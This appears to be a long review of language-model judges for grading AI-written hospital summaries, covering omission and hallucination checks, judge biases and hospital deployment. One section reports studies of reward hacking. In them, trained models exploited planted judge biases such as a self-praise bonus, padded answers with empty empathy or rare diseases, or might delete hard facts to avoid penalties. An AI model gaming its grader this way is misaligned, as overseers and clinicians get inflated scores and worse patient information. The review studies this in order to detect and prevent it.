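The single prompt's higher detection rate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The difference in false-alarm rates could be, since there were three and seven false alarms among 112 sound notes. The single prompt's rates come from a majority vote over three runs, but its listed price is for one call. Running it three times, as in the test, would probably cost about 14 cents, still less than a third of the pipeline's price.

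The pipeline's flags are more useful than a score to the person who receives them. A flag such as "Check whether the note records the penicillin allergy" takes seconds to act on, while a score of 9 means rereading the whole note against the transcript. But the pipeline is poor at spotting false statements, because adding an invented appointment to a note doesn't remove any of the listed facts. A hospital that uses it needs a separate check for accuracy.

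Even the better method misses nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission. Both methods fail when a fact missing from one part of the note is restated in another. For example, the allergy section might omit an allergy while the plan still advises against penicillin. In 90% of such pairs, the remaining mention was under a different heading. These omissions are less dangerous than complete ones because a careful reader can still find the fact, but a doctor who checks only the allergy section will miss it.

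The results were much less clear on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial products, 87 of which had a verified omission. The pipeline caught 51.7% of those 87 but also flagged 22.4% of the notes in which earlier checks had found no omission. For the single prompt, the figures were 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier checks missed. With a stricter cut-off chosen on the real notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best ordinary judge caught 29.9% at a rate of 9.8%, so the advantage of checking fact by fact was smaller than on the constructed pairs.

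The results also call for caution because nearly all of them come from one family of judge models. No independent clinicians labelled the omissions, and the pipeline resembles the procedure that created the omissions, with the same model listing the facts in both. A simpler recipe with different prompts and a different model for listing facts reached a similar paired score (0.801), so the resemblance is less likely to explain the result. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed and, without knowing which verdict came from which, sided with the pipeline every time. However, that physician was one of the authors, and the authors' company sells evaluation software.

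### Who decides which facts matter?

The usefulness of a fact list depends on how well it grades each fact's importance. The physician author graded ten facts that the pipeline had rated critical, without seeing its grades, and rated only one of them critical. After seeing the pipeline's grades and reconsidering, the physician rated six critical. All ten facts mattered clinically, but a stricter definition of "critical" would have flagged fewer.

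One solution is to let clinicians choose the facts. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), senior physicians picked three key facts for each of 30 hospital patients, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. Ten language models then voted on whether each fact appeared in a model-written discharge summary. On one set of 30 summaries, the models' vote had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority verdict of seven physicians, while individual physicians averaged 0.67 with the majority of the other six. On a second set, the models' kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 above the physicians' average.

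These are among the best results for any judge of completeness, but the models had an easier task than Fox and colleagues' judges. The models only had to look for facts that someone had already chosen, as with a clinician's case-specific rubric. If the penicillin allergy is not one of the three chosen facts, a summary that omits it can still get full marks.

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, had a model estimate importance from the diagnosis. It lists the facts in a conversation between patient and clinician, identifies those missing from the written history, and draws up a list of possible diagnoses. Each missing fact gets a penalty of 1 if it is critical to those diagnoses, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise. A second score rewards rarity. If n facts point to the same underlying mechanism for a diagnosis, each scores 1/n, so pain and swelling that both suggest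 inflammation get 0.5 each. The summary's total is:

omission score = sum over missing facts of the larger of (importance penalty, highest rarity score)

In the paper's example, low haemoglobin in a tired and dizzy patient scores 1, and the patient's trip to Vermont scores 0.1. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease. The rarity score is meant for such cases and gives full weight to a single clue to an unlikely diagnosis. However, the method can underrate facts that matter for treatment but not for diagnosis. A penicillin allergy, for example, does little to explain a patient's cough, so it might score only 0.1.

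### Learning importance from past summaries

*OmitEHR*, from November 2026, learns importance from what clinicians have included in their own summaries. Its rule combines salience, the estimated probability that a clinician would include a sentence's content, with coverage, which records whether the new summary already contains it:

candidate omissions = the K most salient source sentences that the summary does not cover

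The researchers used GPT-5-mini to label 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 hospital admissions. Each label recorded whether the clinician's account of the hospital course left the sentence out, reflected it indirectly or stated it directly. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these labels from the sentence, its position and the rest of the record. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks every sentence, and a large language model checks only the top 100 against the summary. This takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents, because the large model doesn't have to process the whole record.

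The blinded clinician review of 25 hospital courses, described earlier, also covered ten candidate omissions per summary from a version in which GPT-5-mini judged importance. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.32 from the other version. The averages for omissions confirmed by both clinicians were 2.84 and 0.68. Counting only the first candidate for each summary, the two versions were about equal, with 48% and 52% confirmed by at least one clinician.

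The clinicians rejected candidates mostly because they thought them unimportant, and they often disagreed with each other (a kappa of 0.43 for OmitEHR's candidates). The review measured only how many candidates were real omissions. Nobody read the full records to find omissions that OmitEHR missed, and there may be many. In a separate test, its top 100 sentences included only 52% of the sentences labelled salient. The rest would never have reached the coverage check, though some of them probably repeat facts that did.

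Past summaries also reflect clinicians' habits. Discharge summaries usually list allergies in their own section, so the narrative of the hospital course may rarely mention them. A model trained on those narratives could learn to rank a penicillin allergy as unimportant. A hospital could avoid this by checking allergies and current medications separately, whatever their rank.

### Choosing how many omissions to miss

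Importance and coverage are both matters of degree, so both need cut-offs. In *CARE*, a model scores every source sentence for importance and for absence from the summary, and the software shows the clinician the sentences that exceed both cut-offs. The method sets the cut-offs statistically, using documents with known omissions, so that the software misses on average no more than a chosen share of the omissions. If that limit is 15%, the method gives 95% confidence that the true average is no higher, provided that new documents resemble those used to set the cut-offs.

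The software met this target on five kinds of text, finding 89% to 92% of the omissions. But for one hospital's discharge summaries, it gave the clinician a lot to read, showing an average of 236 of the 359 sentences in the source notes. It was more selective for short records, showing 29% of sentences from consultations and 26% from radiology reports. The guarantee also depends on labels from GPT-5. When two clinicians labelled a small sample of consultations themselves, the software missed 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21% by the other's.

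In a small trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with the software. They highlighted 50.4% of the omissions when working without it. When they used it, 79.0% were either highlighted by the clinician or flagged by the software, and reviews took no longer. This comparison favors the software because it counts every flag as a success, even if the clinician didn't act on it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance, and an automated check found that the edited summaries improved by similar amounts with and without the software.

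### When there is no record to check against

Grading completeness fact by fact works only if there is a standard for which facts to include. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots' answers to patients' questions, where the judge has no medical record and must use general knowledge to decide what an answer should have covered. The judges' AUC, the probability of rating a randomly chosen incomplete answer as worse than a randomly chosen complete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all answers.

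On one of the two datasets, a model first wrote a checklist for each question and then graded the answer against it. The AUC was 0.50 or 0.51 for all three judge models, so the checklist gave no advantage. A hospital summary is easier to grade because the facts are in the record, although the judge still has to identify which ones matter.

Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often gave different reasons. In one example, the clinician's objection was that the answer didn't tell a pregnant patient to avoid weights that might drop on the abdomen, while the judge's was that it lacked a list of warning signs. The judge's reasons fully covered the clinician's concern in 24.6% of such cases and had nothing in common with it in 30.2%. GPT-5 Mini made these comparisons, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the mismatch is a good reason to make a judge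 name the missing fact, since a statistic based only on verdicts would count all these cases as agreement.

### Checking accuracy claim by claim

To check accuracy, the software does the reverse, splitting the summary into separate claims and looking for each one in the source record. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built such a system for patients' electronic records. Because a record may be too long to search in full for every claim, the software first retrieves the passages most likely to be relevant, and a language model then decides whether they support the claim.

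The pneumonia summary might yield five claims: the patient is 68, had pneumonia, improved on antibiotics, continued warfarin throughout the stay and had worsening kidney function. The record supports all but the warfarin claim, which the note from day two contradicts. The search should return that note. If it returns only the admission note, which lists warfarin as a home medication, the model may wrongly accept the claim. This kind of checker can fail because of its search even when its language model reasons well.

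Grolleau and colleagues object that the system doesn't distinguish the most important claims from the rest. They also cite a study in which some models extracted up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. That difference affects any score based on the share of supported claims. If one model splits a summary into five claims and one is false, the error rate is 20%. If another splits the same summary into 13 claims and one is false, the rate is about 8%. Hospitals can fairly compare such percentages only when the same model did the splitting.

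*MedVAL* (2025) both finds errors and grades the risk they pose. In one example, the findings of a chest X-ray were normal, but the model-written conclusion called the X-ray suggestive of pneumonia and mentioned calcified blood vessels that were not in the findings. A physician and GPT-4o, acting as the judge, both rated the text Level 4, or high risk. On conclusions written from radiology findings, the judge's risk grades correlated strongly with physicians' grades, while ROUGE-L and BERTScore correlated only weakly. Radiology reports are very short, though, so this is little evidence about summaries of long records.

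Checking for false statements also takes less of a clinician's time than checking for omissions. The hallucination check in *CARE* flagged about eight sentences per discharge summary, while its omission check showed 236, partly because a summary contains far fewer sentences than the notes behind it. On a small sample of three kinds of document, the hallucination check caught 88% of the hallucinated sentences that clinicians had identified.

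### Which statements count as hallucinations?

Claim-by-claim checking needs a rule for statements that are reasonable but don't appear in the source. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) showed how much that rule affects the measured hallucination rate. The team, from the medical software company Augnito, had a model write notes from 100 consultations. A judge told to reject anything not explicitly stated in the transcript gave an average hallucination rate of 35.2%, which fell to 9.1% when the instructions allowed rewording and reasonable medical inference. Human annotators gave a rate of 10.4%.

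The strict judge rejected some claims that no clinician would call hallucinations. It rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril, and "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting". Besides new instructions, the second judge received entries from medical dictionaries and drug lists, and could look for support in every section of the note. The fall from 35% to 9% is the combined effect of these changes.

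The close match with the human annotators is also weaker evidence than it looks. The paper compares only average rates, which can match even if the judge and the annotators rejected different claims.

Some inferences that the second judge accepted are more doubtful. In the paper's sample case, it allowed "alert, in no acute distress" because the patient's vital signs were normal, but the transcript contains no vital signs. It also allowed a suggestion to consider a specialist referral because guidelines recommend one, although the doctor never mentioned it. Reviewers in Williams and colleagues' study counted unarranged specialist follow-up as a hallucination. The sample note also records "smoked for about fifteen years" as a "15 pack-year history", which is true only if the patient smoked a pack a day.

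Clinicians would probably accept more inference in a draft note than in a hospital summary. A doctor who has just seen the patient can correct a draft note before signing it, so a suggested diagnosis may be welcome. The reader of a hospital summary may never have met the patient and will take a diagnosis or plan as the treating team's decision. Under a sensible rule for summaries, graders would accept synonyms, brand names and plain restatements of test results, but reject any diagnosis, examination finding or plan that is not in the record, unless the summary marks it as an inference. If the pneumonia record showed only rising creatinine, a marker of kidney function, "kidney function worsened" would pass, but "kidney damage caused by the antibiotic" would not.

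## What shifts a grade besides the quality of the summary

Two summaries that report the same facts equally well should get the same grade, but the grade can also depend on which model wrote the summary, how long it is, whether the judge reads it first or second, and how the prompt is worded. Few studies have tested these effects on hospital summaries. Most of the clinical evidence comes from answers to medical questions and replies to patients.

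### Favouring text from the same model

A model probably applies much the same standards when it writes and when it grades, so it tends to rate its own text highly. Li and colleagues describe a second mechanism, in which models from one family share gaps in knowledge, so a judge may miss an error that a related model made.

Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, compared two sets of replies to 157 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. The care team had written one set and a bot built on GPT-4 wrote the other. Three clinicians graded the replies without knowing the source. They scored the care team higher on completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot higher only on empathy. The model graders used the same rubric and favoured the bot. These are their average totals out of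 20:

| Judge | Bot | Care team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.70 | 15.83 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.05 | 13.14 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.50 | 13.57 | 1.93 |

GPT-4 also graded the replies, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. According to the text, GPT-4 rated the bot's replies higher, while a caption gives the care team the higher average.

Length can't explain the models' preference for the bot's replies, which averaged 135 words against the care team's 132. A real difference in quality might explain the empathy scores, since the clinicians also preferred the bot's replies there. They preferred the care team's replies on the other three criteria, but they may be biased towards human answers. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, human raters had 2.65 times the odds of giving a higher rating to a human's answer. The equivalent figure for a model rating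 answers from its own family was 1.66 for Gemini and 1.23 for GPT-5.

The Mayo results are poor evidence of same-model preference, whatever their cause, because Gemini and Llama favoured the bot by as much as GPT-4o did. All three judges seem to grade model-written text higher. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found the same tendency in open models that graded German clinical text. This tendency matters most when a hospital compares a model's summaries with those its doctors wrote, and it should largely cancel out when the comparison is between two models' summaries.

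To isolate same-model preference, researchers can keep the text fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges - rank from the model that wrote it

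All eight judges favoured their own answers, placing them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The bias was smallest for a Qwen model, at 0.32 places, and largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94. The published averages imply that Sol placed its own answers at about 1.7, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97, but the other judges already placed its answers at about 2.0, so its bias could hardly have been larger.

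Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether a particular judge ranked its own answers correctly. But the judges can't all have done so, because they gave their own answers an average rank of 3.4, and the true ranks of eight answers must average 4.5.

When a judge grades its own answers, its scores are harder to interpret than its rankings because scores also depend on how strict the judge is. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Five of its nine judges had also written answers, and four of those five marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from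 other families did, but a judge that was lenient with everyone would produce the same result. The PDSQI-9 study found no significant self-preference, but its consistency ICC could not detect a fixed bonus for a judge's own summaries.

Comparing how two judges score the same two summarisers removes the effect of each judge's general strictness. Suppose judge A gives summariser A's work 4.5 and summariser B's 4.0, while judge B gives them 4.2 and 4.1. The gap is 0.5 for judge A and 0.1 for judge B. The summaries' quality can't explain the 0.4 difference between these gaps, because both judges read the same summaries. General strictness can't explain it either, because it cancels out within each gap. Physicians' scores would show which judge is responsible.

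Hiding the writer's name hardly reduces the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the rubric made no real difference either. A judge from another model family is a better choice, although it may still favour model-written text over a doctor's.

### Length and polish

Longer answers tend to get better grades. In the same study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. That could be fair, because a longer answer may contain more useful information.

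*The Unreliable Judges* found that language models give long answers higher scores at least partly for reasons other than quality. The study compared six models with 71 human experts, then shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the questions. The models still gave high scores to long answers, but not to short ones. The experts' scores did not correlate with length.

General evidence suggests that the effect of length on grades varies between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred padded answers, a Claude model preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for length in any of its judges. A hospital therefore has to test the judge it plans to use for length bias.

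Some judges also undervalue short text. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined 40 research interview excerpts on which a model and human raters disagreed most. Ten contained brief replies such as "No. Not really", which the model usually scored lower than the human raters did. In a clinical summary, a phrase as brief as "no known allergies" may be all the reader needs.

Polish can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues report that judges mistake clear organisation for completeness and an assertive tone for credibility. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, three models scored 80 summaries on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.87 with experts' scores for the same quality and 0.85 with those for the other qualities, so each score was in effect an overall grade. This did little harm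 if the good summaries were good in every respect, but it would be dangerous with the invented pneumonia draft, which is well organised but wrong about warfarin.

Grading fact by fact reduces both problems, because repetition and smooth prose don't add required facts. But padding can still lower the percentage of claims that are false. If one of a summary's five claims is false, adding five true but trivial claims halves its error rate from 20% to 10%. Counting the false claims instead of reporting a percentage avoids this.

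### Order in a pair

When a judge compares two summaries, it may favour the one in a particular position. Suppose it picks the first summary in 20% of pairs regardless of quality and judges the rest fairly. If a hospital always lists the new version first, that version will win 60% of comparisons even when the two are equally good.

In Chen and colleagues' study, swapping the order of two medical summaries changed GPT-4's verdict for about a quarter of the pairs. The German audit also found substantial position bias. Replacing the audit's expert panel with a model judge reversed 41.7% of the winners (confidence interval 27% to 58%), though order was only one possible cause.

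Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal position bias. *Reliability without Validity*, which is general rather than clinical evidence, found severe position bias in two commercially used judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable.

The usual remedy, which Chen and colleagues used, is to count a win only if the same summary wins in both orders. In the example, this turns the 60–40 split into 40 wins each and 20 ties. It also doubles the number of comparisons, and the ties are likely to be the close pairs, which are common when both products are competent. Scoring each summary separately avoids the problem. Few researchers seem to check or correct for such biases. Li and colleagues found that only eight of 134 healthcare studies did so, for example by swapping the order or checking for a preference for length.

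### Wording of the prompt

A single sentence in the prompt can change how strictly a model grades. Li and colleagues cite a model examiner in medical education that marked leniently until its prompt included an instruction to be stricter. A cut-off chosen with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

In the German audit, adding detailed rules for each criterion made most judges less reliable and lowered their agreement with the experts. This conflicts with the evidence that good score descriptions improve grading, and suggests that the benefit depends on the judge and the rules.

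Small changes of wording may matter less for newer models. *What Makes a Good Response?* tried two rewordings of each prompt with GPT-5.4. Agreement with human raters was lower than with the original prompts but still strong. A hospital can average the scores from several wordings to make them steadier, but averaging won't correct an omission that every wording shares, such as failing to mention allergies.

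### Predicting the verdict from the rubric alone

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's verdict could be predicted without the text it was grading. Four small models wrote answers, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, judged them against HealthBench's physician-written criteria. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the wording of the criteria alone.

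Accuracy means little here without the base rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common verdict. The base rates below are for the larger of the study's two sets of HealthBench questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on "met" and on "not met" verdicts, so always guessing the same verdict gives 50%.

| Model that wrote the answers | Classifier's accuracy | Base rate | Balanced accuracy |
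|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 82.6% | 89.4% | 80.1% |
| Llama | 84.2% | 88.1% | 81.7% |
| MedGemma | 88.6% | 83.4% | 86.7% |
| MedLlama | 90.0% | 78.3% | 88.1% |

For Gemma and Llama, the classifier was less accurate than always guessing the more common verdict. But the balanced accuracies were well above 50%, so the wording contains information about the verdict.

Predictable verdicts don't prove that the judge ignored the summaries. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts could be partly predicted without reading the summaries. In the pneumonia case, nearly every summary will mention pneumonia, while fewer will say that the team stopped warfarin on day two.

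A more direct test is to change the answer and see whether the verdict changes. For each of 493 criteria, Bagaria and colleagues had a model write one answer that met the criterion and one that broke it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing, and got both wrong in 17.8%. Some of the answers may not have met or broken the criterion as intended, but the result is still very poor.

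The researchers also reversed the criteria and kept the answers fixed. The verdict changed as they expected in 17% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32% for Llama's. This test is less convincing because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". In most cases the judge returned "not met" both times.

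A much stronger judge would probably do better on both tests. A hospital can check its own judge by giving it another patient's summary with the pneumonia rubric. Any case-specific criterion that the judge still marks as met needs investigation.

### Judges that rarely abstain

Sometimes the correct response from the judge is "can't tell." For example, if the notes it receives lack the entry from day two, it can't determine whether the patient stayed on warfarin.

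Philipp and colleagues gave ten physicians and nine models the option to abstain when they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of the 19,000 answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two that agreed most closely with the physicians, never abstained. The two smallest models abstained on 4% and 6% of answers, but did not consistently abstain more on harder questions.

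The judges may have good reason to abstain rarely. They had a reference answer to consult, and a physician may abstain on a question from another specialty that a model can handle. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' consensus about as well as a typical physician did (a kappa of 0.69 against 0.71). But its wrong verdicts look the same as its right ones, so a hospital can't use abstentions to decide which cases a clinician should review.

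The study tested cases where the judge lacked expertise, but with summaries the greater danger is that the judge lacks evidence. Offering an "abstain" option isn't enough to make judges use it. A hospital could also require the judge to quote the passage that supports each verdict, and treat a verdict without one as unresolved. This won't catch omissions the judge never notices, and a judge may quote an outdated passage, such as the admission note that lists warfarin.

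### Tuning a summariser to its judge

Developers often use a judge's scores to improve the summariser. They may keep whichever prompt scores best, or use reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn high scores. The scores reflect both real quality and the judge's biases, so they can rise because the summaries are better or because they fit those biases more closely. If the same judge then evaluates the finished summariser, the same biases will inflate the final grade.

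The clearest experiment is on health answers, not summaries. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on HealthBench with a judge that had a known, deliberately added bias. The judge gave a bonus for a particular feature, such as self-praise, and the researchers tracked the score with and without the bonus. With three of the four biases they tried, the model found the trick. The judge's score continued to rise while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. These are the models' HealthBench scores after training:

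| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Judge without added bias | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Training with the self-praise bonus made the model worse than it was before training. However, the researchers chose a large bonus, and a real judge's biases may be smaller and harder for a model to find.

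Similar problems have appeared without a planted bias. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a patient-interviewing model that learned to repeat empathetic statements with little information because they raised its empathy score. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a diagnostic model added rare diseases to every case and gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases.

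Judges catch false statements much more often than omissions, so a summariser could learn to avoid losing points by leaving out anything difficult. For example, it might delete an incorrect sentence about warfarin instead of correcting it.

Using a different judge for the final evaluation reduces the risk, but the two judges may share biases. On a general test graded by another model, two of Wang and colleagues' three biased models scored about as well as the model trained without the bonus. Falling agreement between judges is a useful warning. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), the correlation between two judges' accuracy scores for medical answers fell from 0.62 to 0.31 after a further stage of training. The *Doctor-R1* team had people read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day, which is a more direct check but expensive.

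### Tests that expose these faults

Changing one thing and grading the summary again reveals most of these faults. For the pneumonia case, the starting point is the corrected summary, which includes the allergy and the fact that the team stopped warfarin on day two.

| Change | Correct result | Fault that the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of two summaries | The same summary wins | Position bias |
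| Show or hide the writer's name | No change | Bias from the label |
| Have another model reword the summary without changing any facts | Same accuracy and completeness | Preference for a model's style |
| Repeat the sentence about pneumonia in different words | Same accuracy and completeness | Credit for length |
| Delete the allergy | Only completeness falls | Missed omission |
| Say that the patient continued warfarin | Accuracy falls, coherence doesn't | Missed error, or one overall impression |
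| Remove the day-two note from the source record | The judge can't verify the warfarin statement | Failure to abstain |

When a tester edits a summary to see whether its grade changes, someone has to check the edited versions. A model that rewords a summary may also change a fact, and an allergy deleted from one part of the summary may still appear in another. The tester also needs to grade the unchanged summary several times. If its score varies by a point between runs, a one-point change after an edit is weak evidence that the edit affected the grade.

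A handful of cases isn't enough to test a judge. If the grade stays the same in all 30 pairs of a test, the true rate of unwanted changes could still be as high as about 10%. Planted errors are often more obvious than real ones, so a judge that catches most planted errors may catch a smaller share of real ones. Once developers have used a set of planted errors to improve the judge, they need new ones to test it.

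## Checking and using a grader in a hospital

Hospitals can download the best-known of these judges, UW Health's PDSQI-9 judge, for free from Epic's open-source repository, according to the health system's November press release, *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026). Epic has also built the rubric into its own evaluation tools. UW Health uses it to test summarisers before clinicians get them, and to monitor the summaries and AI-drafted notes already in its record system.

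The download contains the rubric, the prompts and the scoring software, but no model. Epic leaves each hospital to connect its own model, so two hospitals that both use "the PDSQI-9 judge" may be running very different graders, as Croxford and colleagues' comparison of models showed.

### What clinicians notice in Epic's and Stanford's summaries

Clinicians use Epic's patient summaries more than 16 million times a month, according to a company spokesperson quoted in Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied an early version at UC San Diego Health. Before the launch, ten physicians tried it on recent patients' records. They rated 208 summaries, 133 of them positively, and commented on 147, praising the content 71 times and reporting missing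 information 46 times, confusing information 20 times and hallucinations or other errors five times. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of its source notes. Another listed a narrowed heart valve as moderate when it was recorded as severe in the cardiology note.

These comment counts don't give an error rate, because nobody checked every summary against the record, and a physician who hasn't read the record can't notice most omissions. The tool was also primitive by current standards. It ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only about 6,000 words of notes and summary together, and 27 comments were about that limit. Some physicians rated a summary positively and then criticised it in the comment, so a hospital that collects only ratings will miss some of the problems its clinicians noticed.

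A newer tool at Stanford wrote 1,274 daily summaries of hospital stays over ten weeks. Physicians could ignore the summaries (Stanford University, 2026) but used them in the final discharge documents in 57% of cases. According to TechTarget, physicians who gave feedback on 100 summaries reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated about 88% of the unedited summaries as having no potential for harm.

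### Three uses that need different evidence

A hospital might use a judge to choose between two summarisers, track average quality from month to month, or stop a faulty summary before a clinician reads it.

A hospital can use a judge that scores too high to choose between summarisers, as long as it overrates both by the same amount. Suppose clinicians would give product A an average of 4.0 and product B 4.1, but the judge adds 0.4 to A's scores and 0.2 to B's. A then wins by 4.4 to 4.3. Clinicians therefore need to grade a sample from each product, so that the hospital can compare how far the judge's scores differ from theirs for each one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that a sample from one model will serve for another, and warns that even a modest remaining bias can lead to the wrong choice when two models are nearly tied.

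Tracking an average requires a judge whose bias stays the same over time. If the monthly score falls from 4.4 to 4.2, the summaries may be worse, the patients may be more complicated, or the judge may have changed. Liao and Chen recommend monitoring the judge for drift as well as the summariser. A simple way to do this is to have the judge regrade a fixed set of old summaries every month, because any change in those scores means the judge has changed.

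Blocking individual summaries is the hardest of the three uses, because the judge's errors on different patients don't cancel out. The hospital needs to know what share of faulty summaries the judge flags and what share of sound ones it flags by mistake, and even a high ICC doesn't provide either figure.

### A thousand notes

Suppose a hospital runs a judge on 1,000 notes, 300 of which have an omission. The table applies rates that Fox and colleagues measured, first on their constructed benchmark and then on notes from commercial products. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

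| Judge | Rates measured on | True flags | False flags | Precision | Faulty notes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt that lists facts first | Benchmark | 111 | 43 | 72% | 189 |
| Yes/no judge, asked eight times | Benchmark | 127 | 225 | 36% | 173 |
| Single prompt, same cut-off | Real notes | 255 | 309 | 45% | 45 |
| Single prompt, stricter cut-off | Real notes | 97 | 36 | 73% | 203 |

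The yes/no judge's precision is barely above the 30% that picking notes at random would give. If a clinician needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking its 352 flags takes 59 hours, while checking the first judge's 154 takes 26 hours. The clinician finds 16 more omissions in the extra 33 hours.

Even the first judge passes many notes with omissions. Of the 846 notes it leaves unflagged, 189 (22%) have an omission, compared with 30% of notes before any checking. The prompt caught a larger share of critical omissions than of minor ones, so the notes that pass are somewhat safer than the 22% suggests. But clinicians may treat a note that passes as already checked. In a pilot at NYU Langone, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents edited AI-written hospital courses less than physician-written ones, although senior physicians found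 more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. A hospital that flags summaries should avoid putting a tick or a green light on the rest.

Precision also depends on how common omissions are. At Stanford's rate of 25%, the first judge's precision would be 66%. If only 5% of notes had an omission, the same judge's precision would be 24%, with 18 true flags and 59 false ones.

In the third row, Fox and colleagues applied the benchmark's cut-off to real notes, flagging every score below 10. At least 90% of the sound benchmark notes scored exactly 10, but only 56% of the real notes with no verified errors did, because real notes generally leave out more facts. The false-alarm rate also ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products, so a hospital that changes supplier needs a new cut-off. Some of the 309 false flags may be real omissions. The results in the fourth row are probably a little too favourable,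 because the researchers chose the stricter cut-off on the same notes they used to test it.

### Correcting an average with a small sample

A biased judge can still help to estimate average quality if clinicians grade some of the same summaries. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the correction for pass/fail verdicts, and the same subtraction works for scores:

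corrected average = judge's average - average of (judge's score - clinicians' score) in the sample

Suppose the judge gives 5,000 summaries an average of 4.4 for accuracy. Clinicians and the judge both grade another 200, chosen at random, and the judge's scores are on average 0.4 higher than the clinicians'. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected average of 4.0.

How much the judge adds depends on how closely it follows the clinicians from one summary to the next. If its scores and theirs have the same standard deviation, s, and a correlation of r, then:

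variance of the gap = 2s²(1 - r)

With s at 1.0 and r at 0.68, the corrected average has a margin of error of about 0.11, compared with 0.14 for the clinicians' 200 scores alone. The 5,000 model grades therefore reduce the margin only as much as about 94 more clinician grades would. At $50 each, those clinician grades would cost $4,700, while 5,200 runs of the judge at two cents each cost $104.

If the correlation is below about 0.5, the subtraction makes the estimate worse than the clinicians' sample alone. None of the six Moscow judges exceeded 0.26 on coherence, and a correlation of 0.26 would give a margin of 0.17. A hospital with such a judge should report only the clinicians' average for coherence.

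For the share of notes with an omission, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that uses the judge's error rates, again estimated from a sample that people have labelled. Written in terms of flags, it is:

true share = (share flagged - false-alarm rate) / (detection rate - false-alarm rate)

The first judge in the table flags 15.4% of the notes, about half the true share. The correction gives (0.154 - 0.062) / (0.369 - 0.062), or 30%. It also gives 30% for the yes/no judge, but that estimate is much less reliable because the judge's detection and false-alarm rates are so close together. If the hospital's estimate of the false-alarm rate is two percentage points too low, the corrected estimate rises to 34% for the first judge and to more than 40% for the yes/no judge.

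Both corrections require a random sample of current summaries. If clinicians grade only the summaries that someone complained about, the gap they find won't apply to the rest.

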